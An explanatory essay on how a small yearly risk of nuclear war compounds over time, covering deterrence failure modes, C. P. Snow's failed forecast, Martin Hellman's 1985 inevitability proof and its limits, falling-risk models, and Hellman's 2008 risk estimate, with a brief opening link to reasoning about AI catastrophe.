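# Compounding Annual Nuclear War Risk and What It Implies for Reasoning About AI Catastrophe

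## Nuclear deterrence, yearly risk, and the claim that disaster becomes near-certain

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The major powers have relied on it for more than sixty years, and in that time no state has used a nuclear weapon in war. Some scientists and engineers, most persistently the Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman, have argued that this record should not reassure us much. They reason that if each year carries even a small chance of nuclear war, and nothing lowers that chance, war becomes almost certain given enough years. The argument interests writers on artificial intelligence because developers may likewise run a small chance of catastrophe with each new system or each further year of use. If the reasoning holds, a risk that looks tolerable once may be intolerable when repeated. Any faults in the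 reasoning may also apply to the AI version.

### How deterrence works and how it fails

A government that considers striking first holds back if it expects to lose its own cities in reply. Scouras (2019) explains in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that this expectation depends on the nuclear forces of the state it would attack. Many commentators in the 1950s thought a handful of bombs would be enough to deter an attack. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with missiles to carry them, and the Americans only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, Russian aggression would still be folly. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, replied in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that Rovere was assuming all ten bombs would arrive. An attacker might shelter the targets, or use civil defence to keep the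 damage bearable. Such worries pushed nuclear states towards weapons that could survive a first strike and procedures for launching quickly on warning of one.

*Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2012), a university course handout, dates deterrence in the present sense from about 1960, because there were too few weapons before then for the word to fit.

Deterrence requires a believable threat, so nuclear weapons must be usable. But weapons that are too easy to use would bring on the war they exist to prevent. The political scientist Joseph Nye, in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), calls this the usability paradox. A state that maintains deterrence therefore also maintains some chance of nuclear war, and the argument about yearly risk starts from that chance.

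Deterrence fails when nuclear war breaks out between states that each rely on the threat of retaliation to prevent it. *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Wan, 2019), a framework from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, sorts the ways this could happen into doctrinal, escalatory, unauthorised and accidental pathways.

A government could start a nuclear war deliberately, following its own plans for using the weapons, perhaps because it is losing a conventional war or believes it can disarm the enemy.

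Escalation to nuclear war starts in a crisis or a conventional war that neither side meant to take so far. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States blockaded Cuba over Soviet missiles there, American destroyers dropped small depth charges to signal Soviet submarines to surface. Hellman writes that two of the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, which President Kennedy and his advisers did not know. One captain, in a submarine hotter than 120 degrees Fahrenheit and out of radio contact, thought that a world war might have begun and talked of striking back until others on board calmed him. Newer kinds of military operation may create more ways for a conflict to escalate. *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026) points to cyber, space and information operations, and to the growing interaction between nuclear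 and non-nuclear forces.

People already worried about false alarms in 1960. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) mentions hints, some from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, that seagulls or meteors might look like aircraft or missiles on radar. A false alarm fits best under Wan's accidental category, although a leader who launches in response to one does so deliberately, believing an attack is under way.

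An unauthorised launch happens when an officer acts without orders. Schelling noted the fear that no air force could screen out every unstable man. Hellman judges that the Soviet commander in Cuba could almost surely have fired his battlefield nuclear weapons without Moscow's permission, since electronic locks on such weapons became common only later.

These categories overlap. The submarine captain's case was escalation and came close to unauthorised launch as well.

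### One weapon or thousands

"Nuclear war" can mean anything from a single explosion in a remote place to an exchange that empties the major powers' arsenals. A few high-altitude detonations meant to damage electronics might kill hardly anyone directly, while attacks on many cities could kill billions. Scouras includes even the small cases in his analysis of global catastrophe because any use of a nuclear weapon makes a large war more likely.

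Well-known estimates of nuclear risk are often vague about which event they cover. This matters because the probability that a single weapon is used is a poor guide to the probability of full-scale war. Kennedy reportedly put the odds during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Scouras reads this as the chance that the Soviets would go to war. Nye reads it as the chance of a nuclear war, though not necessarily an unlimited one, and Hellman allows that it might refer to a conventional war between the superpowers. Hellman's own method first estimates the probability that a crisis leads to the use of any nuclear weapon, then the probability that this use escalates to full-scale nuclear war, meaning a large exchange between major powers. Full-scale war must be less likely than the use of any nuclear weapon, unless every first use is certain to escalate.

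### Why a probability of nuclear war needs a period

When people ask Hellman for the probability of a nuclear war, he answers that they should ask for the probability *each year*, because the question has no answer without a time period. If the chance is 0.1% a year, it comes to roughly 1% over ten years and roughly 10% over a century. All three numbers describe the same danger, so a person who hears one of them without its period cannot judge how serious the danger is.

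Published estimates are easy to misread when they cover different periods. Scouras lists two about nuclear terrorism. The political scientist Graham Allison gave a 50% chance that terrorists would detonate a nuclear bomb within a decade, and the physicist Richard Garwin gave a 20% chance per year of an attack on an American or European city. Garwin's estimate is higher despite the smaller number, because 20% a year, held constant, comes to about 90% over ten years, while Allison's 50% over a decade is a little under 7% a year. Garwin's estimate is also more alarming because it covers a narrower event.

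The 20% is an *annual probability*, the chance that an event happens in a given year. The 90% is a *cumulative probability*, the chance that it happens at least once over a stated period. Calculating the cumulative probability from the annual one is called *compounding*.

Hellman finds that most people think more easily in terms of a *time horizon*, which is one divided by the annual probability, so 0.1% a year becomes a horizon of 1,000 years. Even with a horizon that long, a child born today, who can expect to live about 78 years, has a nearly 8% chance of experiencing the event, which Hellman rounds to 10%. The table gives his equivalents for full-scale nuclear war, which he assumes would kill most people. He bases the reactor column on a design standard that allows a modern plant at most one chance in a million of catastrophic failure each year, and the last column on an assumed one death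 per 100,000 parachute jumps.

| Time horizon | Annual probability | Chance that a child born today dies this way | Reactors around your town for equal risk | Parachute jumps for equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | almost 100% | 100,000 | 30 a day |
| 100 years | 1% | 50% | 10,000 | 3 a day |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 10% | 1,000 | 2 a week |
| 10,000 years | 0.01% | 1% | 100 | 1 a month |
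| 100,000 years | 0.001% | 0.1% | 10 | 1 a year |

Hellman suspects that the vast majority of people would accept nothing shorter than the 10,000-year row.

A time horizon describes the current level of risk, much as a speedometer shows a car's current speed. Hellman warns that a horizon of 1,000 years does not mean that we should expect to last 1,000 years, because the risk changes with time. The current level of risk is called a *hazard rate*, the rate at which an event that has not yet happened is expected to happen, per unit of exposure. It can rise in a crisis and fall when tensions ease. When it is small and steady, it nearly equals the annual probability.

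The *exposure unit* is whatever we count as one chance for the event to occur. A year is convenient, but we could use other units. Hellman, in *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* (1985), compared the world's position to Russian roulette and counted each small war, each threat of violence, and each day on which a missile or computer could fail as a pull of the trigger. These happen at very different rates. If the danger comes mostly from computer faults, a quiet decade adds about as much risk as a tense one, but if it comes mostly from confrontations between the powers, a decade without any confrontations adds little.

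Trials are *independent* when their outcomes do not affect one another and share no hidden common cause. Coin tosses are independent, and the chance of at least one head rises from 50% in one toss to 99.9% in ten. Nye grants that a purely accidental war might fit this model, but he thinks such wars are rare, and he compares the rest of international politics to loaded dice. He argues that the chance of war was lower in 1963 because it had been so high in 1962.

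### Snow's forecast

The English novelist C. P. Snow (1905–1980), who had trained as a scientist and spent twenty years as a government official, made a well-known early version of the claim in a 1960 address, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, which the journal *Science* printed in January 1961. Snow argued that scientists do more than make tools for others to use, and that they have a moral duty to speak up because they know things that politicians do not. He said they knew that plutonium was relatively easy to make, so a dozen or more states could equip themselves with bombs in perhaps six years. He said they also knew "with the certainty of statistical truth" that if enough states had enough weapons, some would blow up "through accident, or folly, or madness".

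Near the end he said governments had two choices. They could accept limits on nuclear arms, beginning with an agreement to stop tests, a course that carried a "finite risk". If they made no agreement, the arms race would speed up, other countries would join in, and China and several more states would have a stock of bombs within six years at most. "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off," he said. He called this a certainty, and said he was speaking as responsibly as he could.

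The forecast failed, as ten years passed without any of the bombs going off, in war or by accident. Mueller (2010), a political scientist who thinks that fear of nuclear weapons has done more harm than the weapons, records this in *Atomic Obsession* alongside other forecasts that also failed. The strategist Herman Kahn doubted, at about the same time as the first forecast, that the world would reach the year 2000, or perhaps even 1965, without a cataclysm unless people thought harder about strategy. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, said that the world was moving inevitably towards a strategic nuclear war.

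The arms race that Snow feared continued, without the result he called certain. His certainty was conditional, and events met his conditions only in part. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, and by 1966 China was the only new country to have tested a weapon. These facts are only a weak defence of his prediction, because both sides could still test underground and, as Mueller observes, the agreements of those years did not reduce either side's nuclear capacity at all. The Soviet Union began an expensive build-up after the Cuban crisis, and each side eventually had more than a thousand intercontinental missiles.

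Later writers have also made Snow's claim stronger. According to Nye, Snow concluded that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty", but those words are not in the address, and Snow spoke of bombs going off, a broader event than war. Hellman did use the phrase in his 1985 paper, but about a third world war and without giving a date.

Snow gave no annual probability, but a 99% chance of an explosion within ten years requires one of about 37%. Ten years without an explosion are strong evidence against a risk that high, but very weak evidence against a risk of 1% a year, which gives a decade without an explosion about a 90% chance. Snow's failed prediction is therefore evidence against his confidence and his timetable, but it does not refute the more general argument.

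### The argument in four steps

Without the deadline, the argument runs as follows.

1. Each year carries some chance of nuclear war.
2. That chance does not fall towards zero as the years go by.
3. To find the chance of getting through many years, we can multiply together the chances of getting through each one.
4. So the chance of getting through all of them shrinks towards nothing, and in the long run nuclear war is nearly certain.

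Given the usability paradox, few people dispute the first step, that each year carries some chance of nuclear war. Mueller comes closest, arguing that the leading powers had strong reasons to avoid fighting each other again, with or without nuclear weapons. If he is right, the yearly chance may be tiny, but the first step requires only that it be above zero.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Scouras writes that even a very low annual likelihood makes catastrophe near-certain over enough years, provided that the likelihood is "nondecreasing". Hellman's 1985 version requires only that the probability stay above zero, which is not enough, as a calculation by Garwin that Nye quotes shows. If the chance is 1% this year and falls each year to 80% of its previous value, the total chance over all future time is only about 5%, even though the yearly chance never reaches zero. Whether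 the second step is true depends on politics and weapons.

Nye's point about loaded dice applies to the second step at least as much as to the third. Multiplying is valid even when the years affect one another, as long as each year's figure is the chance of war given that the earlier years passed without one. Independence matters because it lets us use the same figure every year. If a scare like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 makes governments more careful, the figure for the following year should be lower. If they forget, it should rise again.

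The conclusion follows if the earlier steps hold, but it doesn't specify how long the long run is. At 1% a year, the cumulative probability is about 63% after a century and doesn't reach 99% for some 460 years. At 0.1% a year, reaching 99% takes about 4,600 years. Nye's article in The Strategist has a 1% chance per forty years growing to 99% after 8,000 years, but the correct figure is about 87%. Nye also notes that people may have more pressing concerns by then. Over a lifetime or a century, the answer depends almost entirely on the yearly figure, with catastrophe probable at 1% and unlikely at 0.1%.

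## How a small yearly probability builds up over time

Suppose that the chance of nuclear war in any one year is p, and that it stays the same from year to year. The chance of getting through the first year without a war is 1 − p. Of the possible histories that reach the second year at peace, the same fraction get through that year too, so the chance of getting through both is (1 − p) × (1 − p). For n years it is (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other history war breaks out at least once, so the cumulative probability is

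1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The 63% that a yearly chance of 1% reaches in a century comes from this formula, because (0.99)¹⁰⁰ is about 0.366.

Adding up the yearly chances overstates the total risk because it counts a century with wars in years 10 and 60 twice. At 1% a year, adding would make war certain after 100 years and 150% certain after 150 years, which is impossible. The error is small as long as the total is small. In *Rethinking National Security*, Hellman says that a risk of one in 500 a year is close to one in six, the odds in Russian roulette, over a life of about 80 years. Adding gives 16%, while the formula gives 14.8%, which is nearer one in seven.

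| Annual probability | Over 10 years | Over 85 years | Over 100 years | Mean wait | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.2% | 9.5% | 1,000 years | 693 years |
| 0.33% | 3.3% | 24.5% | 28.1% | 303 years | 210 years |
| 1% | 9.6% | 57.4% | 63.4% | 100 years | 69 years |
| 3% | 26.3% | 92.5% | 95.2% | 33 years | 23 years |
| 10% | 65.1% | 99.99% | 99.997% | 10 years | 7 years |

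Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, takes 85 years as the life expectancy of a child born today. He thinks the yearly risk of a major nuclear war is between a third of a percent and 3%, having ruled out figures much higher or lower. Across that range, the child's lifetime risk runs from about a quarter to more than nine in ten, so a seemingly modest uncertainty about the yearly risk becomes a large uncertainty over a lifetime.

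If p is constant, past years without a war also don't change the future risk. At 1% a year, a world that has gone fifty years without a nuclear war has a 63% chance of one in the next hundred years, the same chance it had over its first hundred.

### The mean wait and the median wait

The mean wait is the average time until war over all possible histories. It is the sum of the chances of still being at peace at the start of each year, 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …. This sum equals 1/p, which is Hellman's time horizon. The median wait is the time by which the cumulative probability of war reaches 50%.

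At a 1% annual risk, the mean time until a nuclear war is 100 years, but the median is 69. About 13% of possible histories go more than two centuries without one, and these long waits raise the mean without changing the median. The same happens in Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin before each pull, the mean wait is six pulls, but more than half of players are dead by the fourth.

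The mean wait before a war is a bad guide to how long a policy is safe. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman argues that 0.1% a year must be too low an estimate, because it would imply that current policies could continue for about a thousand years before the probability of destroying civilisation became significant. But a thousand years is the mean wait at that rate, and the chance of war is already 9.5% after one century and passes 50% after seven. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman (2020) himself calls a risk of almost 10% over a century unacceptably high.

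### Hellman's proof of 1985

Hellman published his proof that nuclear war was inevitable in the Winter 1985 issue of *The Bent*, the magazine of the American engineering society Tau Beta Pi, while he was on leave from Stanford to work for the Beyond War movement.

He begins by dividing the world's possible conditions into two states, global war and "armed defense", his term for everything short of global war, including limited wars. Before nuclear weapons, the world could move back and forth between them. It entered global war in 1914, left it in 1918, entered it again in 1939 and left in 1945.

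Hellman's model assumes that, because of nuclear weapons, a third world war would end civilisation, so once the world enters the state of global war it stays there. Mathematicians call a state with no exit an *absorbing state*. Hellman concedes that parts of the evidence for such complete destruction are open to dispute, but he adopts the assumption as a safety margin, as engineers do when they plan for the worst case because lives are at stake.

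He then argues that the chance of entering global war is above zero, citing occasions from Iran in 1946 to the Persian Gulf under Carter and Reagan when American presidents threatened to use nuclear weapons or considered it. These examples support the claim, which is all his proof requires, but they aren't enough to establish whether the yearly chance is one in ten or one in ten thousand.

Hellman illustrates this with two games. In the first, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and then dies. The chance of dying within n tosses is 1 − (0.5)ⁿ, which is 50% after one toss, 75% after two and 99.9999% after twenty. The second game is Russian roulette, where the chance of dying within n pulls is 1 − (5/6)ⁿ. This is 16.7% after one pull, 66.5% after six, 97.4% after twenty, and within about one part in a hundred million of certainty after a hundred. The lower chance of death per turn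 makes the game last longer on average, but anyone who keeps playing dies "with probability one", as mathematicians put it.

The coin game has the same diagram as the nuclear world, with a state of being alive, an absorbing state of being dead, and some chance each turn of moving from the first to the second. Hellman concludes that war is certain for any chance above zero, whether it is one in two, one in six or one in six hundred, and even if it "varies with time".

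The absorbing state matters less to this conclusion than its place in the argument suggests, because even a world that can recover from global wars is certain to have one eventually if the yearly chance is constant and above zero. The absorbing state adds only that no other global war could follow the first.

Hellman also describes a third state, a "world beyond war", in which nations have given up war altogether. It is absorbing too, so a world that reaches it is safe for good. He attaches no numbers to it, but suppose each year brings a 1% chance of global war and a 2% chance of moving permanently beyond war. The world must eventually end up in one state or the other, and the chance that it ends in war is one in three. In general, the eventual chance of war is w/(w + b), where w is the yearly chance of war and b is the yearly chance of moving beyond it. War is certain only if b is zero,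 which is what Hellman means by staying on "our current path".

### Adding up many small daily chances

Hellman's later essay *Nuclear War* applies the same argument to single days. It lists dangers that are present every day: that one of some forty conflicts then under way will escalate, that a crisis will unsettle the two superpowers' interlocking command systems, that a computer or missile will fail, that a group of officials under pressure will make a rash decision, that someone responsible for the weapons will be drunk or drugged, or that terrorists will build a bomb. He says these small chances add up to a significant probability over a decade and make nuclear war "virtually inevitable" over a century.

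To illustrate, he imagines a revolver with 600 chambers, one of them loaded, and a player who pulls the trigger once a day. The player has a roughly 5% chance of dying in the first month, and half of such players would die within about fourteen months.

The essay is right that many small chances can make a large one, but its conclusion depends on the daily chance of nuclear war, and it gives no figure for that. If all the dangers together carry a chance of one in 36,000 a day, the chance of war is 1% a year and 63% over a century. To reach 99% in a century, which seems a fair reading of "virtually inevitable", the daily chance must be about one in 8,000, or 4.5% a year. At one in a million a day, the century's total is under 4%. A person could reasonably call all three daily chances small. Hellman does report how often some dangerous events occurred, such as 3,703 low-level false alerts in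 the United States in 1979 and the first half of 1980, but turning that count into a probability also requires the chance that an average alert leads to war.

### Where the proof breaks

The essay opens with the Martingale, a gambling system in which a player doubles the stake after every loss. A win must come eventually and would leave the player one dollar ahead, but Hellman points out that the system works only with unlimited funds. His own argument depends on unlimited time, because it assumes that the yearly risk continues forever without falling much.

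To see exactly how much safer they would have to become, we need the formula for a yearly chance that changes. If the chances in successive years are p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, the chance of getting through n years is the product

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compared the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to one turn at Russian roulette every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to one turn a year. These comparisons imply annual risks of about 1.2% and 16.7%, respectively. A century at the lower rate gives a 70% chance of nuclear war. If three of the hundred years are at the higher rate, the chance rises to 82%.

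Hellman's claim about varying probabilities is correct in that example because the yearly chance never drops below 1.2%. The chance of surviving n years is therefore at most (0.988)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The same is true of any minimum above zero, even one in a million, although the chance of survival could then take far longer to approach zero.

Without a floor on the yearly chance of war, the claim can fail. If the sum of all the yearly chances, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …, grows without limit, the chance of surviving forever is zero. If the sum is finite and no single year makes war certain, the chance of surviving forever is above zero.

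If the yearly probabilities have a finite sum, then after some year the remaining ones add up to less than a half. The chance of at least one war in those later years cannot exceed that sum, so the chance of getting through all of them is more than a half. The chance of getting through the finite number of earlier years is also above zero, so the chance of never having a war, which is the product of the two, is above zero.

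If the sum S of the yearly probabilities grows without limit, the chance of survival goes to zero. For each yearly probability p, 1 − p is never larger than e^(−p), where e is about 2.718. When we multiply across the years, the chance of survival is therefore never larger than e^(−S), which goes to zero as S grows.

If the risk of nuclear war started at 1% a year and halved every year, it would never reach zero, but the yearly chances would add up to only 2%, so the probability of a war ever happening would be about 2%. This answers the advocates of abolishing nuclear weapons who, as Nye (2023) describes in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, argue that even halving the risk every year would never eliminate it. The arithmetic is simpler than Nye's loaded dice analogy, and it holds even if every year is independent of the others.

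War can be certain eventually even if the yearly risk falls toward zero. Suppose the chance is 1% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on. The sum of these chances grows without limit, so war is certain in Hellman's sense, meaning that its probability approaches one over time. But it would take roughly 10³⁰ years for the probability to reach 50%, and the universe is only about 10¹⁰ years old, so this kind of certainty may have no practical importance for people.

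### What steady reductions achieve

Avenhaus, Fichtner and two colleagues (1989) studied steadily falling risk soon after Hellman's paper. In *The Probability of Nuclear War*, they start with some yearly probability of war and multiply it by a constant reduction factor each year. They find that the probability that war ever occurs is then below one, whatever the starting value. It goes to one if the yearly probability doesn't fall, or if the proportion by which it falls each year itself shrinks at a constant rate.

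If the yearly chance of war starts at p and falls by a constant proportion r each year, the chances over all future years add up to p/r, and the probability that war ever occurs is slightly above 1 − e^(−p/r). If the chance starts at 1% and falls by 2% a year, to 0.98% in the second year, the sum is 0.5 and the eventual probability is about 39%. If it falls by 10% a year instead, the sum is 0.1 and the eventual probability is about 9.5%. The same formula applies to Garwin's calculation, in which the risk falls by 20% a year.

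| Starting annual probability | No reduction | Falls 1% a year | Falls 2% a year | Falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33% | certain | 28% | 15% | 3% |
| 1% | certain | 63% | 39% | 9.5% |
| 3% | certain | 95% | 78% | 26% |

Avenhaus and colleagues stress the reduction factor in particular, and the table suggests why. Lowering the starting probability still leaves nuclear war certain in the long run unless the probability also falls by some fixed percentage each year.

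Their result about shrinking reductions is more sobering. Suppose that governments cut a 1% annual risk by 10% in the first year, but that each later cut is a tenth smaller than the one before, falling to 9%, then 8.1%, and so on. The cuts fade so quickly that the risk levels off at about 0.36% a year. Because it never goes lower, war is again certain in the long run. An effort that starts strongly and then loses momentum would look much like this.

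It is also a strong assumption that the annual risk will keep falling at the same rate forever. A fall of 2% a year would have to bring a 1% risk down to 0.13% after one century and below 0.02% after two. In his later essay, Hellman argues that even eliminating every nuclear weapon would not end the danger, because people would still know how to build new ones and would be under great pressure to do so in a war. If he is right, the annual risk cannot fall below some minimum, and nuclear war is again certain eventually. But a minimum of 0.01% a year would add only about 1% per century, so the cumulative risk would take tens of thousands of years to approach certainty.

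Most of the danger in these falling-risk cases comes early. Of the 39% in the example with 2% reductions, about 35 percentage points fall within the first hundred years. How the risk changes over the next few decades therefore matters much more than whether it stops falling in the distant future.

### When the yearly figure is itself uncertain

So far we have treated p as known, even where it changed over time. In practice nobody knows it, and we can be uncertain both about which years will be dangerous and about how high the risk is in general.

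Not knowing when the dangerous periods will come has little effect on an estimate of cumulative risk. Hellman accepts that the risk has varied enormously, and suggests that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis carried more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. He still uses a constant rate for the future because, he argues, we have little or no idea when such periods will occur. The arithmetic mostly supports him. If ten years in a century each carry a 10% chance of war and the other ninety carry none, the cumulative probability is 65% wherever the ten years fall, because the yearly chances of avoiding war can be multiplied in any order. A constant 1% a year, which is the same average risk, gives 63%.

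Uncertainty about the general level of risk has a much larger effect. Suppose the yearly chance of war is fixed, and we think it is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average is 1%, which is the right figure for the coming year. Over a century, though, the lower rate gives a 9.5% chance of war and the higher rate gives 85.3%. These average 47%, well below the 63% from compounding a known 1%.

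The gap arises because the same unknown rate applies to every year, so the years are no longer independent from our point of view. Wars are concentrated in the histories where the rate is high, and a second or third war in the same history adds nothing to the chance of at least one. The histories that stay peaceful are mostly ones where the rate is low. After a century without war, we should therefore raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to about 86% and reduce the chance of war in the next year from 1% to about 0.35%, even though the actual rate has not changed.

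Likewise, any uncertainty about the yearly rate lowers the cumulative probability over more than one year, as long as the average rate stays the same. In this example the effect is small over ten years, 9.2% instead of 9.6%, but it grows over longer periods. The median wait also rises from 69 years to about 116, and the mean from 100 years to 526, because half of the weight is on a rate whose own mean wait is a thousand years. Compounding a single best guess over a century will therefore overstate the danger, unless the guess already allows for this uncertainty.

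Even if we don't know which of the two constant rates is right, war is still certain eventually, because both are above zero. The eventual probability can be lower if the risk might decline over time. For example, if we think a 1% annual risk is equally likely to stay constant forever or to fall by 10% a year, the eventual probability is the average of 100% and 9.5%, or about 55%.

### "Certain eventually" and "likely within a lifetime"

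Hellman builds his chapter around a disagreement between two former American secretaries of defence about how long the world can rely on nuclear deterrence. James Schlesinger thought the United States would need deterrence "more or less in perpetuity". Robert McNamara said that "the indefinite combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons will destroy nations". Hellman estimates the present risk at around 1% a year and sides with McNamara.

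McNamara's sentence, however, is about an indefinite future, and no estimate of the present risk can establish it without an assumption about how that risk will change. If the risk is 1% a year and does not fall quickly, nuclear war is more likely than not within the lifetime of a child born today. This claim does not require proof that nuclear war is inevitable, so the flaw in the 1985 proof weakens it only to a limited extent. A child who lives for 85 years faces a 57% chance of nuclear war if the risk stays at 1% a year, and still a 34% chance if the risk starts at 1% and falls by 2% every year.

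For nuclear war to be more likely than not within an 85-year lifetime, the yearly chance has to be at least about 0.8% if it stays constant, or start at about 1.7% or more if it falls by 2% a year. Someone who thinks the true figure is 0.1% should reject the claim that war is more likely than not, but might still find the resulting 8% lifetime risk intolerable. Hellman emphasizes this point when he compares one chance in 500 a year to playing Russian roulette with the next generation.

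How much yearly risk is acceptable also depends on how long the risk lasts. Hellman suggests that the highest acceptable yearly probability might have to decrease over time, because a level that is tolerable for a decade may not be tolerable for a century. On this view, a government could accept 0.1% a year for ten years, a total risk of about 1%, while moving toward a lower level, but refuse to accept it permanently.

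Nye reaches a similar position from moral philosophy. He thinks we owe later generations a high chance of survival, which does not require eliminating all risk, and he declines to add up the interests of unknown people over many centuries. He says we can live moral lives with Garwin's 5% total risk over all time. Garwin's schedule is demanding, though. Starting at 1%, the yearly chance of nuclear war would have to fall to about a tenth of that within ten years and keep falling at the same rate.

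## Hellman's estimates of how often deterrence fails

Hellman has estimated the yearly chance of nuclear war in two ways. In 2008 he multiplied the chances of the steps that could lead from a dispute over Cuba to full-scale nuclear war and got 0.02% to 0.5% a year. In 2020 and 2021 he argued more simply that 10% a year is too high and 0.1% too low, which leaves about 1%. Both estimates depend heavily on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and on judgments about how close it came to nuclear war.

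### The 2008 calculation

Hellman published *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* in the spring 2008 issue of *The Bent*, the magazine that had printed his 1985 proof. He claimed in the abstract that nobody had analysed the risk of nuclear deterrence before. In a summary of the paper, he wrote that he had searched the literature and consulted experts, and found no estimate of how often deterrence fails. He considered this a serious gap because people were rejecting changes to nuclear policy as too risky without knowing how risky the existing policy was.

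Hellman used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), an engineering method that estimates the chance of a rare accident from the chances of the steps leading to it. Because he was working alone, he considered a single accident chain, a crisis over Cuba. His course handout *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* divides the chain into four steps.

1. Something happens that could start a major crisis over Cuba. Hellman counted three such initiating events in the fifty years from 1960 to 2010, or 6% a year.
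2. The event leads to a crisis. One of the three did, so he used a chance of one in three, which gives a 2% chance of a Cuban crisis each year.
3. Someone uses a nuclear weapon during the crisis. He put this at 10% to 50%, which gives 0.2% to 1% a year.
4. The use of that weapon leads to full-scale nuclear war. His final range of 0.02% to 0.5% a year implies that he put this at 10% to 50% as well.

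Each chance after the first is conditional on the earlier steps, so Hellman could multiply them.

Hellman's later accounts give different ranges for the third step. The handout has 10% to 50%, but in his 2021 chapter he recalls using 1% to 50%. The 2008 paper almost certainly used 10% to 50%, the range reported in a Stanford University article, *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (Blackman, 2009). That range also fits the paper's published result, which a forum post reprinting parts of the appendix, *Brief Discussion of Asteroid & Nuclear Risk from paper by Hellman*, gives as between 2 in 10,000 and 5 in 1,000 a year. If the third step had started at 1%, the lower result would require every use of a nuclear weapon to escalate to full-scale war, while the higher result would require only half of them to. The 1% may come from the odds that participants gave for the crisis, which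 ran from 1% to 50% before Hellman discounted the lowest.

Other writers sometimes quote the result of the third step as Hellman's estimate. Scouras, for example, gives 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which matches the chance that a Cuban crisis leads to any use of a nuclear weapon. Hellman's estimate for full-scale war is two to ten times lower.

Hellman got the bottom of his range by multiplying the lowest values together and the top by multiplying the highest. The true figure is near one end only if the values for the two uncertain steps are both low or both high. The middle of the range, measured by the geometric mean, is 0.1% a year.

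Hellman presents the range as a lower bound because it leaves out other causes, such as faults in command and control and nuclear terrorism. In the same appendix he said he thought the risk from all causes was about 1% a year, so that figure didn't come from the Cuba calculation. Cuban crises would account for half of the 1% at the top of his range and a fiftieth at the bottom, and causes he had not analysed would account for the rest.

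Hellman's range leaves out some causes of nuclear war, so it could be a lower bound on the total risk if he was right about the danger of a Cuban-type crisis. If he greatly overestimated that danger, the range could still be higher than the total risk.

Two outside experts who looked at Hellman's calculation for the magazine IEEE Spectrum were fairly positive. J. Wesley Hines, a professor of nuclear engineering, called the method justified, according to text reposted on the technology news site Slashdot. He said that some people could argue with the numbers, but that Hellman gives logical reasons for them and admits their large uncertainties. The risk consultant Robert Charette agreed with Hines, but thought Hellman should also have examined "the other side of the risk equation".

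### The three initiating events

The American missiles in Turkey clearly belong on Hellman's list. The United States began to deploy these nuclear-armed Jupiter missiles in 1961, and they became operational in spring 1962, a few months before the Soviet Union sent missiles to Cuba. President Eisenhower had anticipated the problem. According to the minutes of a 1959 meeting, he said that the United States might have to take offensive military action if Mexico or Cuba began to receive Soviet missiles. Hellman writes that the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, and the covert operations after it, also helped lead Khrushchev to offer the weapons and Castro to accept them.

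Hellman's next event is President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, to stop arms that he believed were reaching rebels in El Salvador. The United States had lifted its blockade as part of the 1962 settlement, so Hellman thinks the Soviets would have responded, perhaps by threatening to bring missiles back. They had another reason to do so because Reagan was deploying Pershing missiles in Western Europe, and only missiles in Cuba could threaten the United States from a similar distance. The event could plausibly have led to a crisis over Cuba, but Reagan only threatened a blockade, whereas the United States actually put missiles in Turkey. If threats count, a complete list for the half century might well be longer than three.

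The American plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe is the weakest case. Russia objected strongly to it, but the plan would involve Cuba only if Russia chose to respond there. A minor scare over Russian bombers and Cuba occurred in July 2008, a few months after the paper came out. Hellman counts the plan as an event that did not produce a crisis, although he says in the handout that it still might.

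These doubts have almost no effect on the result. Hellman multiplies the rate of initiating events, 3 in 50 years, by the fraction that became crises, 1 in 3, which gives one crisis in 50 years, or 2% a year. The number of initiating events cancels out, so removing the missile defence plan (2/50 × 1/2) or adding five more threats (8/50 × 1/8) still gives 2%. The number would matter only if Hellman had estimated the chance that an event becomes a crisis from other evidence.

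Hellman considered whether one in three is still right. Governments may have learned from 1962, which would make the chance lower today, but he says the later events would not have occurred if they had learned enough. He judged that these considerations roughly cancel out. The record of missile deployments is similarly mixed. Nur Bilge Criss writes in *Strategic Nuclear Missiles in Turkey* that after the crisis the United States abandoned the idea of deploying strategic missiles in other NATO countries. Twenty years later, however, it deployed the Pershings.

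The 2% estimate is based on a single crisis. Hellman allows that the rate might be from 1% to 4% a year, but one event is very little evidence. With one event in fifty years, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.05% to 11% a year.

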